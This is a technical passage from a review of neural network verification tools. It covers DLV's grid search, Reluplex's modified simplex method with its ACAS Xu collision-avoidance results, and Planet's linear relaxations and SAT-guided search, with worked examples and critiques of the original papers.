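Huang and colleagues reply in the 2017 version of their paper that the benefits of handling continuous spaces directly "are not yet clear", citing Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. That argument explains why adversarial examples exist, but does not imply that a coarse grid will find them. The reply would hold if the network were linear between neighbouring grid points. The inputs to which a linear classifier gives one label form a convex set, so if all corners of a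 box have the same label, the whole box does. But a ReLU network bends wherever a ReLU changes phase, and in the running example the bend at x = 0 hides the error.

DLV is therefore not an exact verifier for continuous regions. It is also unsound, because it can report that a region is safe when the region contains a misclassified input. An exhaustive search would determine exactly whether any grid point is misclassified, but the feature-by-feature search used on image networks does not achieve this.

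Later surveys treat DLV with similar caution. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), whose first author also led the work on DLV, lists Reluplex and Planet among the methods with deterministic guarantees, but not DLV. It still repeats the claim that DLV is guaranteed to find any misclassification. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that discretisation can miss violations and does not guarantee completeness.

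When DLV finds a change of label, that result is more reliable than a "safe" verdict, because DLV has run the real network on the input. The input may still be a poor adversarial example, because a small region in a hidden layer can correspond to a large change in the image. Huang and colleagues report that people could recognise the modifications to their CIFAR-10 images.

DLV's main advantages are that it can handle more types of network than Reluplex, and larger ones. Its search is not tied to one activation function, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge, whereas Reluplex depends on ReLUs. Huang and colleagues doubted that Reluplex would scale to practical networks, because it had been demonstrated on networks with 300 ReLUs, while their MNIST network alone had 630,016. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because DLV runs the network on a limited number of points, which a computer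 can do for a network of almost any size. Ehlers notes that DLV does not support general properties. Huang and colleagues concede that verification takes time exponential in the number of features and is prohibitively complex for larger images.

### Proofs from a grid

A grid can support a proof if the user knows how fast the network's output can change, as Zakrzewski had shown for small networks. In the running example, the network's output never changes faster than its input. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.4 above the threshold, so every input from 0.1 to 0.9 must be "large". The grid point −0.5 covers the inputs from −0.9 to −0.1 in the same way, and 1.5 covers the rest of the region. Only the interval between −0.1 and 0.1, where the errors are, remains uncovered, so a method that uses this bound would not declare the region safe.

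Some of DLV's developers took this route in their next papers. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) identified conditions under which a Lipschitz constant guarantees that no adversarial examples exist. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) used a grid to approximate the distance to the nearest adversarial example and proved that the grid spacing limits the error.

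This replaces the assumption about minimal manipulations with one that users can check more easily, but a tight Lipschitz constant is difficult to estimate. If the constant is too large, like Szegedy and colleagues' bound for AlexNet, the grid has to be extremely fine. Wu and colleagues also consider the full search intractable. Their tool, DeepGame, instead computes lower and upper bounds on the distance and gradually tightens them, so a user who stops it early still has a range that contains the distance.

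## Reluplex: a simplex method that repairs ReLU violations

DLV can miss a violation that lies between its grid points. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in February 2017, searches the whole continuous region with a modified simplex method. Ordinary simplex starts from values that break some of the bounds and corrects them one at a time. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the value its input implies, repairs the mismatch later, and splits the query into the ReLU's active and inactive cases only if repairs keep failing.

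Katz and colleagues extend linear arithmetic with the constraint ReLU(z, r), which holds exactly when r = max(0, z). With the if-then-else encoding, the SAT part of an SMT solver has to choose a phase for each ReLU. In Reluplex, the theory solver handles the ReLUs and passes one to the SAT part only when it needs to split on that ReLU.

### Paired variables and the tableau

Each ReLU becomes a pair of variables. The equations connect its input z to the preceding layer and its output r to the next layer, but no equation connects z to r. The running network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has the pairs (z₁, r₁) and (z₂, r₂) and three equations:

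a₁ = −x + z₁
a₂ = x + z₂
a₃ = −r₁ − r₂ + y

The extra variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ each have lower and upper bounds of 0. When they are within these bounds, the equations become z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = r₁ + r₂.

These equations form the tableau. As in ordinary simplex, the variables on the left are basic and those on the right are non-basic. Reluplex also stores a current value, a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every variable. It keeps a list of the ReLU pairs as well. When it changes a non-basic variable, it changes each basic variable by the same amount times the non-basic variable's coefficient in that basic variable's equation. The current values therefore always satisfy the equations, though they may violate bounds or ReLUs.

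### The rules

In this table, v is any variable, w is a non-basic variable, and (z, r) is a ReLU pair:

| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Update | v is non-basic, and v < l(v) or v > u(v) | moves v to a value between l(v) and u(v) |
| Pivot | v is basic and out of bounds, and some w can move within its own bounds to bring v closer | swaps v and w |
| Failure | v is basic and out of bounds, and no such w exists | returns UNSAT for this branch |
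| Update_b | z is non-basic, r ≠ max(0, z) and r ≥ 0 | sets z := r |
| Update_f | r is non-basic and r ≠ max(0, z) | sets r := max(0, z) |
| PivotForRelu | z or r is basic, and w has a non-zero coefficient in its equation | swaps that variable and w |
| ReluSplit | l(z) < 0 and u(z) > 0 | creates two branches, one with u(z) := 0 (inactive) and one with l(z) := 0 (active) |
| ReluSuccess | l(v) ≤ v ≤ u(v) for every v, and r = max(0, z) for every pair | returns SAT |

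The Update, Pivot and Failure rules come from ordinary simplex. Update_b and Update_f repair a ReLU by changing its input or its output, but they can only change a non-basic variable. If both variables in the pair are basic, PivotForRelu first makes one of them non-basic.

### A satisfiable query without a split

The first running query asks whether y can be at least 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues work through the same example. All variables start at 0, and Reluplex repairs a ReLU only when every bound holds:

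1. The output y is too low, so Update raises it to 0.5. This also raises a₃ to 0.5, above its upper bound of 0.
2. Reluplex swaps a₃ with r₁ and returns a₃ to 0, which raises r₁ to 0.5. Every bound now holds, but the first ReLU has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5.
3. Update_b repairs this ReLU by raising z₁ to 0.5. Now a₁ is too high.
4. Reluplex swaps a₁ with x and returns a₁ to 0. This raises x to 0.5, and a₂ becomes too high.
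5. Reluplex swaps a₂ with z₂ and returns a₂ to 0, which lowers z₂ to −0.5.

| After step | x | z₁ | r₁ | z₂ | r₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
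| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, all bounds hold and both outputs match their inputs, so the answer is SAT with x = 0.5. Reluplex found this solution with one repair and no splits.

### When repairs keep failing

This run went well partly because of a lucky choice in step 4. To lower a₁ = −x + z₁, simplex can either raise x or lower z₁. If it lowers z₁, it undoes the repair, and the first ReLU again has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. Both z₁ and r₁ are now basic, so Reluplex applies PivotForRelu. If it swaps z₁ with a₁, it returns to its state after step 2 and can repeat the same moves forever.

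Reluplex therefore counts how often it applies Update_b, Update_f or PivotForRelu to each ReLU, and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches five. In the loop above, this happens in the third round. Katz and colleagues chose five because it worked well in experiments. Splitting on every unstable ReLU at the start would also guarantee an answer, but the solver would have to search all combinations of phases.

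The limit on repairs also explains why the procedure terminates. With a suitable rule for choosing variables, simplex always reaches a point where either all bounds hold or Failure applies. The procedure repairs each ReLU only a few times before splitting on it, and the network has finitely many ReLUs, so every branch ends.

This argument holds only if a ReLU needs no more repairs after a split, which the rule in the 2017 paper does not ensure. In the loop above, the active branch only adds the bound z₁ ≥ 0, which z₁ = 0 already satisfies. Since r₁ is still 0.5, the ReLU remains violated. It cannot be split again because l(z₁) is no longer negative, and the loop can continue.

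Katz and colleagues closed this gap in the 2022 journal version, where the active branch also adds the equation r = z and the inactive branch sets r to 0. The original program probably did something similar, because the 2017 paper describes ReLUs as "fixed" in a phase.

### Bound derivation

Reluplex avoids many splits by deriving tighter bounds from the tableau. For a basic variable v = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …, it computes the largest possible value of the right-hand side by using the upper bound u(w) for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound l(w) for each variable with a negative one. This value is the new upper bound on v. Swapping u and l gives the new lower bound. For example, if v = 2w₁ − w₂, with w₁ between 0 and 1 and w₂ between 2 and 3, then v lies between −3 and 0.

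Reluplex can fix a ReLU's phase without a split when only one phase is possible. A ReLU must be inactive if its input cannot be positive, and it must be active if its input cannot be negative or its output has to be positive.

This is enough to answer the second running query, which asks whether y can be at least 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 0.4. Suppose that pivots have made z₁, z₂ and y basic:

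1. From z₁ = x + a₁, Reluplex derives that z₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. The first ReLU is active, so r₁ = z₁.
2. From z₂ = −x + a₂, it derives that z₂ lies between −0.4 and 0. The second ReLU is inactive, so r₂ = 0.
3. From y = r₁ + r₂ + a₃, it derives that y is at most 0.4. But y must be at least 0.5, so the query is UNSAT.

When a split is necessary, bound derivation often fixes the phases of other ReLUs too. For example, a network with two copies each of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can compute y = 2|x|. Thrun's validity interval analysis could not prove that y stays below 1 for x between −0.4 and 0.4, but Reluplex can do so by splitting on one copy of ReLU(x). In the active branch, x is at least 0, which fixes the phases of the other three ReLUs and gives y = 2x, at most 0.8. In the inactive branch, y = −2x, which is also at most 0.8. One split is therefore enough, without a search through all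 16 combinations of phases.

After each pivot, Reluplex tightens only the bounds of the variable that has just become basic. It tightens bounds across the whole tableau once every few thousand pivots.

Derived bounds also help Reluplex backtrack. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch has no solution. Simple backtracking would undo only the latest split, but the contradiction may come from an earlier one. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that is eight splits deep when it reaches a contradiction caused by split 5. It can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 at once, without trying their other phases. SAT solvers also use this technique, called back-jumping.

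The solver can optionally use a shortcut called under-approximation, which ignores a small part of the search region. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −0.001 and 5, the solver can raise the lower bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. Any solution it then finds is real, but an UNSAT answer does not rule out a solution in the part it ignored.

### Soundness in theory and in floating point

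Katz and colleagues prove that the rules are sound if the solver uses exact arithmetic. The proof for SAT answers is short. Pivots rewrite the equations without changing their solutions, and bounds only become tighter, so values that pass the checks in ReluSuccess also satisfy the original query.

The proof for UNSAT answers shows that if the query has a solution, at least one branch keeps it. Derived bounds follow from the equations, so they exclude no solutions, and a split covers both z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0. The Failure rule cannot apply to a branch that still contains a solution, because if a basic variable is below its lower bound, at least one non-basic variable can move towards its value in that solution and raise the basic variable. Reluplex answers UNSAT only if every branch fails, so it cannot do so when a solution exists.

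The implementation uses floating-point numbers for speed, so each pivot can add a rounding error to the tableau. The program tries to avoid dividing by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it also measures the accumulated error by putting the current values into the original equations and adding up the differences between the two sides. If the total exceeds 0.000001, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations with a short series of pivots. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

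Katz and colleagues state that these precautions increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. The check measures errors in the current values, but an UNSAT answer also depends on bounds derived from the rounded tableau. Katz and colleagues describe no similar check for those bounds. For later work, they suggest repeating the key steps in exact arithmetic or producing a proof that a separate program can check.

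### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers stored the advice in a look-up table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 prototype networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The advisory with the lowest score is the best. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine times until the aircraft lose vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds.

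This design suited verification, although the developers had chosen it for other reasons. Kuper and colleagues point out that many small networks are easier to verify than one large one, and that networks with many narrow layers are generally easier than networks with a few wide ones. Reluplex's results on ACAS Xu may therefore overstate what it could do with 300 ReLUs arranged differently.

### The ten properties

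Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, the first four on many networks and the rest on one network each. "Clear" in this table means the clear-of-conflict advisory:

| Property | What it requires | Result | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear is at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 394,517 for the proofs |
| 2 | Same situation: clear is never the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 violated | 463 for the proof, 82,419 for the violations |
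| 3 | Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: clear is not the best | 42 proved | 28,156 |
| 4 | Intruder close, straight ahead and moving away more slowly: clear is not the best | 42 proved | 12,475 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right is the best | proved | 19,355 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: clear is the best | proved | 180,288 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: a strong turn is never the best | timed out | – |
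| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: clear or weak left is the best | violated | 40,102 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left is the best | proved | 99,634 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: clear is the best | proved | 19,944 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 ended in a violation and 5 timed out. The completed checks together took about ten days of computing. Checking property 4 took about five minutes per network, and checking property 1 took about 2.7 hours per network. The single proof of property 6 took 50 hours.

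Reluplex avoided most of the possible search on property 1. The deepest series of nested splits averaged 47 across the 41 networks. A complete search tree of that depth has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ branches, but Reluplex made only about 37,000 splits per network. The greatest depth for any property was 69, for property 8. Katz and colleagues write that splitting on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. This fits properties 3 and 4, where the depth averaged 22 and 21, but for most of the other properties it was between 44 and 55, or 15 to 18 per cent of the ReLUs.

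The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be a problem with the property. Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn in every network tested for property 2. This explains why "clear" need not be the best advisory when the intruder is far away, but it explains less well why "clear" should ever be the worst of the five, as it was in the violations.

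When checking Property 8, Reluplex took 11 hours to find an input for which the network's advice differed from the look-up table's. Simulations had already shown this fault, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

The time-out on property 7 shows the method's limits. The property is simple but covers the network's whole input range, and Katz and colleagues attribute the difficulty to that large range and the particular network. Property 8 uses a similar network with narrower ranges for the angles and speeds.

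Some of the proved properties matter less for safety than they appear to. In property 3, for example, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and fly almost straight at each other, one at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. They would pass within a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. The proof rules out an absurd advisory, but advice would have to come much earlier to be useful.

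A proof about one network's advice does not show that an aircraft following it will avoid a collision, because that depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft move. Earlier work analyzed the look-up table to find regions where no collision can occur, and Katz and colleagues propose combining that analysis with Reluplex.

### Local robustness tests

For their 25 local robustness queries on one network, Katz and colleagues picked the five inputs arbitrarily and measured the radius as the largest change to any single input value. The times are in seconds:

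| Input | Radius 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robust, 57 | robust, 609 | violated, 24 | violated, 239 | violated, 135 |
| 2 | robust, 5 | robust, 57 | robust, 285 | robust, 1,167 | robust, 5,880 |
| 3 | robust, 1 | robust, 53 | robust, 99 | robust, 436 | robust, 863 |
| 4 | robust, 7 | robust, 656 | violated, 1,168 | violated, 977 | violated, 2 |
| 5 | robust, 6 | robust, 221 | robust, 1,331 | robust, 4,344 | robust, 14,560 |

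Proofs take much longer as the radius grows, probably because more ReLUs become unstable. For input 5, a tenfold increase in the radius raised the time from 6 seconds to about four hours. The time to find a violation follows no clear pattern. For input 4, Reluplex needed almost 20 minutes at a radius of 0.05 but only 2 seconds at 0.1. The larger region contains every violation in the smaller one and probably many more.

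The largest radius at which the network is robust lies between 0.025 and 0.05 for inputs 1 and 4, and is at least 0.1 for the other three.

### What came after Reluplex

Katz and colleagues described their program as a proof of concept, and it handled only fully connected networks with ReLUs. By 2018, Kuper and colleagues were extending it to other activation functions by approximating them with straight lines. In 2019, a team that included Katz and Barrett released its successor, Marabou. It is also an SMT-based verifier, but it supports more activation functions and network structures, reads files from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and can divide the work among several processors. It analyzes the network as a whole to reduce the search.

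Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image. They needed further work because their many nodes make verification slow. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz returned to NeVer's idea of verifying a simplified network first and refining it when necessary.

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the original Reluplex to only the fully connected layers of a convolutional network. These layers classify the feature values that the convolutional and pooling layers compute from an image. Reluplex searches a neighbourhood of one image's feature values for values that receive a different label. If it finds any, the method works backwards through the earlier layers to construct an image that produces them. If the constraints on the pixels have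 no solution, the method discards the counterexample as spurious.

In one test, on an image of a handwritten 6, the classification was robust when each feature could change by up to 0.2. When the limit was 0.3, Reluplex found features that the network classified as a 5. These results do not establish how much the image itself can change, because a tiny change to the pixels might move a feature by more than 0.2. DLV's regions in hidden layers had the same weakness.

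The backward step also seems to contain an error. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in a small window. To match a changed feature, Xu and colleagues lower only the values in the window that exceed the new maximum. This works when the feature has to fall, but if it has to rise from 6 to 7, the method changes nothing and the largest value remains 6. The resulting image may therefore not produce the features that Reluplex found. The original network still misclassified all the constructed images in their retraining experiment, so the method can produce useful adversarial examples.

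*Conv-Reluplex* is weak evidence that current research still relies on the original tool. Its most recent dated reference is from 2018, and Xu and colleagues do not compare their method with Marabou.

The ACAS Xu networks have lasted longer than the program, and Hjort and Rezine still used them in 2026. The 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues has 1,327 citations in Scopus, but this figure does not separate researchers who use the algorithm from those who cite it as background.

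## Planet: a SAT search guided by a linear relaxation

Ehlers published Planet in May 2017 and presented it at a verification conference that October. It divides the work differently from Reluplex. A SAT solver chooses phases for the nodes one by one, and a linear program checks whether the choices so far can still lead to a solution. For nodes without a phase, the linear program uses constraints that contain every input-output pair the node can produce. The tighter these constraints are, the earlier Planet can reject a bad choice, and sometimes they are enough to settle the query before the search begins.

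### Enclosing a ReLU in a triangle

Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output r = max(0, z) then meets three linear constraints:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u × (z − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold because a maximum is at least as large as each of the values it is taken over. The third bounds the output from above by the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. The graph is flat and then rises, so it never goes above this line.

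The constraints form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No tighter linear constraints on z and r are possible, because all three corners lie on the ReLU's graph and any region bounded by linear constraints that contains them also contains the triangle between them.

The running network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how much this helps. Let x lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and ask whether y can be at least 0.6. Interval arithmetic allows each hidden node to reach 0.5, so it allows y to reach 1 and cannot answer the query. With l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, the third constraint gives

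ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.25 and ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.25

Adding the two cancels x and leaves y ≤ 0.5, so the query is UNSAT. A single linear program proves this without a split.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* works through a similar example, in which y = −|x₁ + x₂|, both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the claim to prove is that y stays above −5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −8, which is too weak to prove the claim, but the triangles give −4, which is enough. The paper prints −3 instead of −4, which cannot be right because its own equations give y = −4 when both inputs are 2.

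### Enclosing a max-pooling node

A max-pooling node outputs d, the largest of its inputs c₁ to cₖ. Planet needs only a lower bound lᵢ on each input:

d ≥ cᵢ for every i
d ≤ (c₁ + … + cₖ) − (l₁ + … + lₖ) + (the largest of the lᵢ)

The second constraint holds because d equals one of the inputs and every other input is at least its own lower bound. Subtracting those other lower bounds from the sum of the inputs therefore leaves at least d. The constraint must hold whichever input is the largest, so it subtracts all the lower bounds and adds back the largest lower bound.

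For two inputs between 0 and 1, it becomes d ≤ c₁ + c₂. If the inputs are 0.3 and 0.4, the constraints allow any d from 0.4 to 0.7, and the true value is 0.4.

Ehlers calls these the tightest possible linear constraints, but this is true only if one ignores the inputs' upper bounds. When both inputs are 1, the constraints allow d = 2, although interval arithmetic separately limits d to 1.

Reluplex has no rule for max-pooling, so a user would have to build each max-pooling node out of ReLUs. A node with 16 inputs takes 15 ReLUs.

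### Using the query to tighten the bounds

The triangles depend on l and u, so better bounds make them smaller. Planet computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic and builds a linear program from the resulting constraints. It then minimises and maximises the value of each node in turn, uses the new bounds to build tighter constraints, and repeats. It stops when the total change in the bounds falls below 1.0. For very large networks, it also stops after 5,000 updates, as long as it has updated every node at least three times.

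Planet includes the query in these linear programs. The bounds then describe only inputs that might be counterexamples, which can be a much smaller set than the whole input region. Ehlers (2019), in *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, demonstrates the effect on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1. One ReLU receives 3x₁ − x₂, the other receives −x₁ + 2x₂, and y is the sum of their outputs. The query is whether y can be at least 2.5:

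| Value | Interval arithmetic | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 | 0.68 to 1 |
| Input of the first ReLU | −1 to 3 | −0.05 to 3 | 1.04 to 3 |
| Output of the first ReLU | 0 to 3 | 0.71 to 3 | same as its input |
| Input of the second ReLU | −1 to 2 | −1 to 1.69 | −1 to 1.32 |
| Output of the second ReLU | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.79 | 0 to 1.46 |
| y | 0 to 5 | 2.5 to 3.59 | 2.5 to 3.26 |

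After one round, the second ReLU can contribute at most 1.79, so the first must contribute at least 0.71 and is therefore active. Planet can then replace the first ReLU with an equation, which makes the next round more precise.

This query is SAT, because y = 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The same process can also prove a query UNSAT. The query y ≥ 3.2 is UNSAT because the true maximum of y is 3, but the first set of triangles allows values up to 3.58. One round of tightening with y ≥ 3.2 as a constraint shows that the first ReLU is active and that the second ReLU's input lies between −0.31 and 1.24. With the new triangle, y is at most 3.05, which proves the query UNSAT before the solver has guessed anything.

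Other verifiers have since adopted the idea. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports that recent studies improved precision significantly by accounting for output constraints.

### The search

If tightening does not settle the query, Planet starts a search based on the SAT solver MiniSat. Each ReLU has two Boolean variables, one for each phase, and each max-pooling node has one for every input that might be the largest. Clauses ensure that exactly one variable per node is true. The search then repeats these steps:

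1. MiniSat applies unit propagation to the phases chosen so far and backtracks if they violate a clause.
2. Planet looks for phases that follow from the chosen ones and the known bounds. If it finds any, it returns to step 1.
3. A linear program tests the chosen phases. Nodes with a phase contribute exact equations, and the others contribute their relaxations.
4. If the linear program has no solution, Planet adds a conflict clause and returns to step 1.
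5. If it has a solution and every node has a phase, the answer is SAT. Otherwise MiniSat guesses another phase.

When the clauses leave no assignment to try, the answer is UNSAT.

Step 2 avoids solving many linear programs. Suppose a max-pooling node takes the larger of two ReLU outputs, the first between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0.1 and 2. If MiniSat makes the first ReLU inactive, its output is 0, so the second must be larger, which fixes the max-pooling node's phase. Planet also works backwards through the network. If the max-pooling node has to output at least 0.5 and the first ReLU is inactive, the second must be active. Planet finds these implied phases by passing bounds through the network, which takes time proportional to the network's size and is much faster than solving a linear program.

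### Elastic filtering

When a linear program has no solution, the simplest conflict clause excludes the whole combination of guesses. Usually only a few of them are to blame. Suppose that MiniSat has made three ReLUs active, with inputs x − 0.2, −x and w, where w is a separate input to the network. The guesses require

x ≥ 0.2, x ≤ 0, w ≥ 0

The first two guesses contradict each other for every value of w. A clause naming all three would let the solver try the first two again with the third ReLU inactive. With 20 irrelevant guesses instead of one, such a clause would exclude only one of about a million combinations of those guesses.

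Planet finds the guesses responsible with elastic filtering, a method that Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991. It gives each guess a slack variable, which measures how far a solution may violate that guess:

1. The constraints become x ≥ 0.2 − s₁, x ≤ s₂ and w ≥ −s₃. The solver minimises the sum of the slacks and might return s₁ = 0.2, with the other two at 0.
2. Planet sets the largest slack, s₁, to 0 for good and solves again. Now s₂ has to be 0.2.
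3. Planet sets s₂ to 0 as well, and no solution remains. The first two guesses are therefore enough for a contradiction.

The new clause states that at least one of the first two ReLUs is inactive.

The ideal result is a contradictory set of constraints that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Chinneck's *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* calls this an irreducible infeasible system. Elastic filtering always returns a contradictory set, but the set can still include a guess that is not necessary for the contradiction. It also requires solving several linear programs for each conflict.

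### Learning from guesses that pass the test

When a linear program has a solution, Planet also uses that solution. It minimizes the outputs of the undecided ReLUs, which tends to push each output down to the lower edge of its triangle, where it equals the true value, max(0, z).

The current guesses are then compatible with the phases of all ReLUs that reach their true values, at least in the relaxation. Planet records this and skips the linear program if MiniSat later chooses those phases.

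The solution can also provide a new clause. If the undecided ReLUs' outputs cannot all be 0, at least one of these ReLUs must be active under the current guesses.

In networks with max-pooling, this second rule seems to be unsafe as Ehlers describes it. The quantity to minimise also includes a tenth of each undecided max-pooling node's output. Suppose x lies between 0 and 2, a ReLU has input 0.05 − 0.05x, and a max-pooling node outputs the larger of x and x/2. The smallest total is 0.05, at x = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0.05. Planet would then require the ReLU to be active, although it is inactive for every x above 1. Those inputs give a larger total only because they increase the max-pooling node's output.

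The paper also requires every max-pooling node to have a correct value in the solution, but the example meets this condition. Such a false clause could make the search miss a counterexample. Minimising only the ReLU outputs would avoid the problem, and networks without max-pooling do not have it.

### Exact answers and the safety margin

Apart from this rule, the method is exact in real arithmetic. Once every node has a phase, the linear program contains no relaxations, so any solution consists of an input and the values the network computes from it. An UNSAT answer is also reliable, because the relaxations include all of the network's possible behaviours, so the conflict clauses exclude none of them.

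The program, however, calculates in double precision. Its only protection against rounding errors is that, during the search, it treats one node value as smaller than another only if they differ by at least 0.0001.

A fixed margin does not guarantee a correct answer, because rounding errors in a linear program might exceed it, and a margin of 0.0001 is large if a network's important values are tiny. Ehlers applies the margin to the linear programs of the search, not to the initial bounds. Those bounds need care too, because rounding a lower bound up or an upper bound down can exclude a real solution. In the 2019 lecture, Ehlers warns that the rounding direction matters, although one lower bound in the slides' example is rounded the wrong way, from about −0.053 to −0.05, which does no harm there.

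The experimental evidence is reassuring but limited. Ehlers argues that the margin was enough for the networks in the study, and saw no disagreement between Planet and Yices, which uses exact arithmetic. Bunel and colleagues later ran several solvers on the vehicle-collision queries, some of which lie extremely close to the boundary between SAT and UNSAT. They report incorrect counterexamples from a direct encoding in Gurobi, but none from Planet.

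### The handwritten digit study

Besides the 500 collision queries, Ehlers tested Planet on a network that classifies MNIST digits. It was a simplified version of LeNet and classified 95.05 per cent of the test images correctly. The paper gives its size as 1,341 nodes and its search space as 2¹⁶² phase combinations, but both figures conflict with the list of layers:

| Layer | Nodes | Phases per node |
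|---|---|---|
| Input | 784 | – |
| Convolutional (linear) | 507 | – |
| Max-pooling | 48 | 16 |
| ReLU | 8 | 2 |
| ReLU output | 10 | 2 |

The listed nodes add up to 1,357. The list is probably correct, since it gives exactly the 9,344 edges that the paper reports. Only 66 of the nodes had phases, but these allow 16⁴⁸ × 2⁸ × 2¹⁰ = 2²¹⁰ combinations, so the search space was much larger than the 2¹⁶² that the paper claims.

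Some queries asked for any image that the network scores as a 2 by a given margin over every other digit. Others started from one image of a 3 and asked whether noise could make the network classify it as a 4:

| Query | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 by a margin of 20 | found | 4 min 25 s |
| A 2 by a margin of 30 | found | 32 min 35 s |
| A 2 by a margin of 35 | timed out | 4 hours |
| A 2 by a margin of 50 | proved impossible | 4 min 41 s |
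| The 3 as a 4, each pixel within ±8% | proved impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| The 3 as a 4, each pixel within ±12% | timed out | 4 hours |
| The 3 as a 4, smooth noise | proved impossible | 9 min 2 s |

The largest possible margin is between 30 and 50. Queries became harder as the required margin approached this maximum from below, but 50 was far enough above it that Planet could quickly prove that margin impossible.

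The smooth-noise query shows an advantage of accepting any linear constraints on the input, because limits on each pixel separately cannot describe this kind of noise. Stains on scanned paper can change a pixel a great deal but rarely produce sharp edges. Ehlers therefore required the noise in neighbouring pixels to differ by at most 5 per cent of the full range, without directly limiting its size. Pixels near the border had to stay unchanged, as in the other noise queries, but the noise could grow by 5 per cent with each pixel inwards and reach about half the full range in the middle of the image.

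These proofs are narrower than local robustness because they cover only one image and one wrong label. The same noise might still make the network classify the 3 as an 8. Urban and Miné say that Planet scales considerably better than earlier work, but also note that it times out on difficult properties.

Network size was a further obstacle. A single linear program took more than 30 minutes on the original LeNet, and Planet solves two for every node in each round of tightening, so Ehlers had to simplify the network.

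### Planet compared with Reluplex

Both tools split a ReLU into the same two phases, but they search in different ways:

| | Planet | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | a phase for every undecided node | values for all variables, and a phase only when repairs to a ReLU keep failing |
| Relaxation of an unstable ReLU | r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, and r below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) | r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u |
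| Main bound tightening | linear programs before the search | derivation from the tableau during the search |
| Use of a contradiction | derives a short clause | finds which splits to undo |
| Non-linear nodes | ReLU and max-pooling | ReLU |

Because of this difference in relaxation, Reluplex has to split once to answer the query at the start of this section, while Planet doesn't have to split. With x between −0.5 and 0.5, Reluplex's constraints allow both hidden nodes to output 0.3 when x is 0, which gives y = 0.6.

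Reluplex has the advantage when a solution exists, because its repairs can find one without fixing the phase of most ReLUs. Planet returns a solution only after every node has a phase, although stored results from earlier linear programs can speed up the last guesses.

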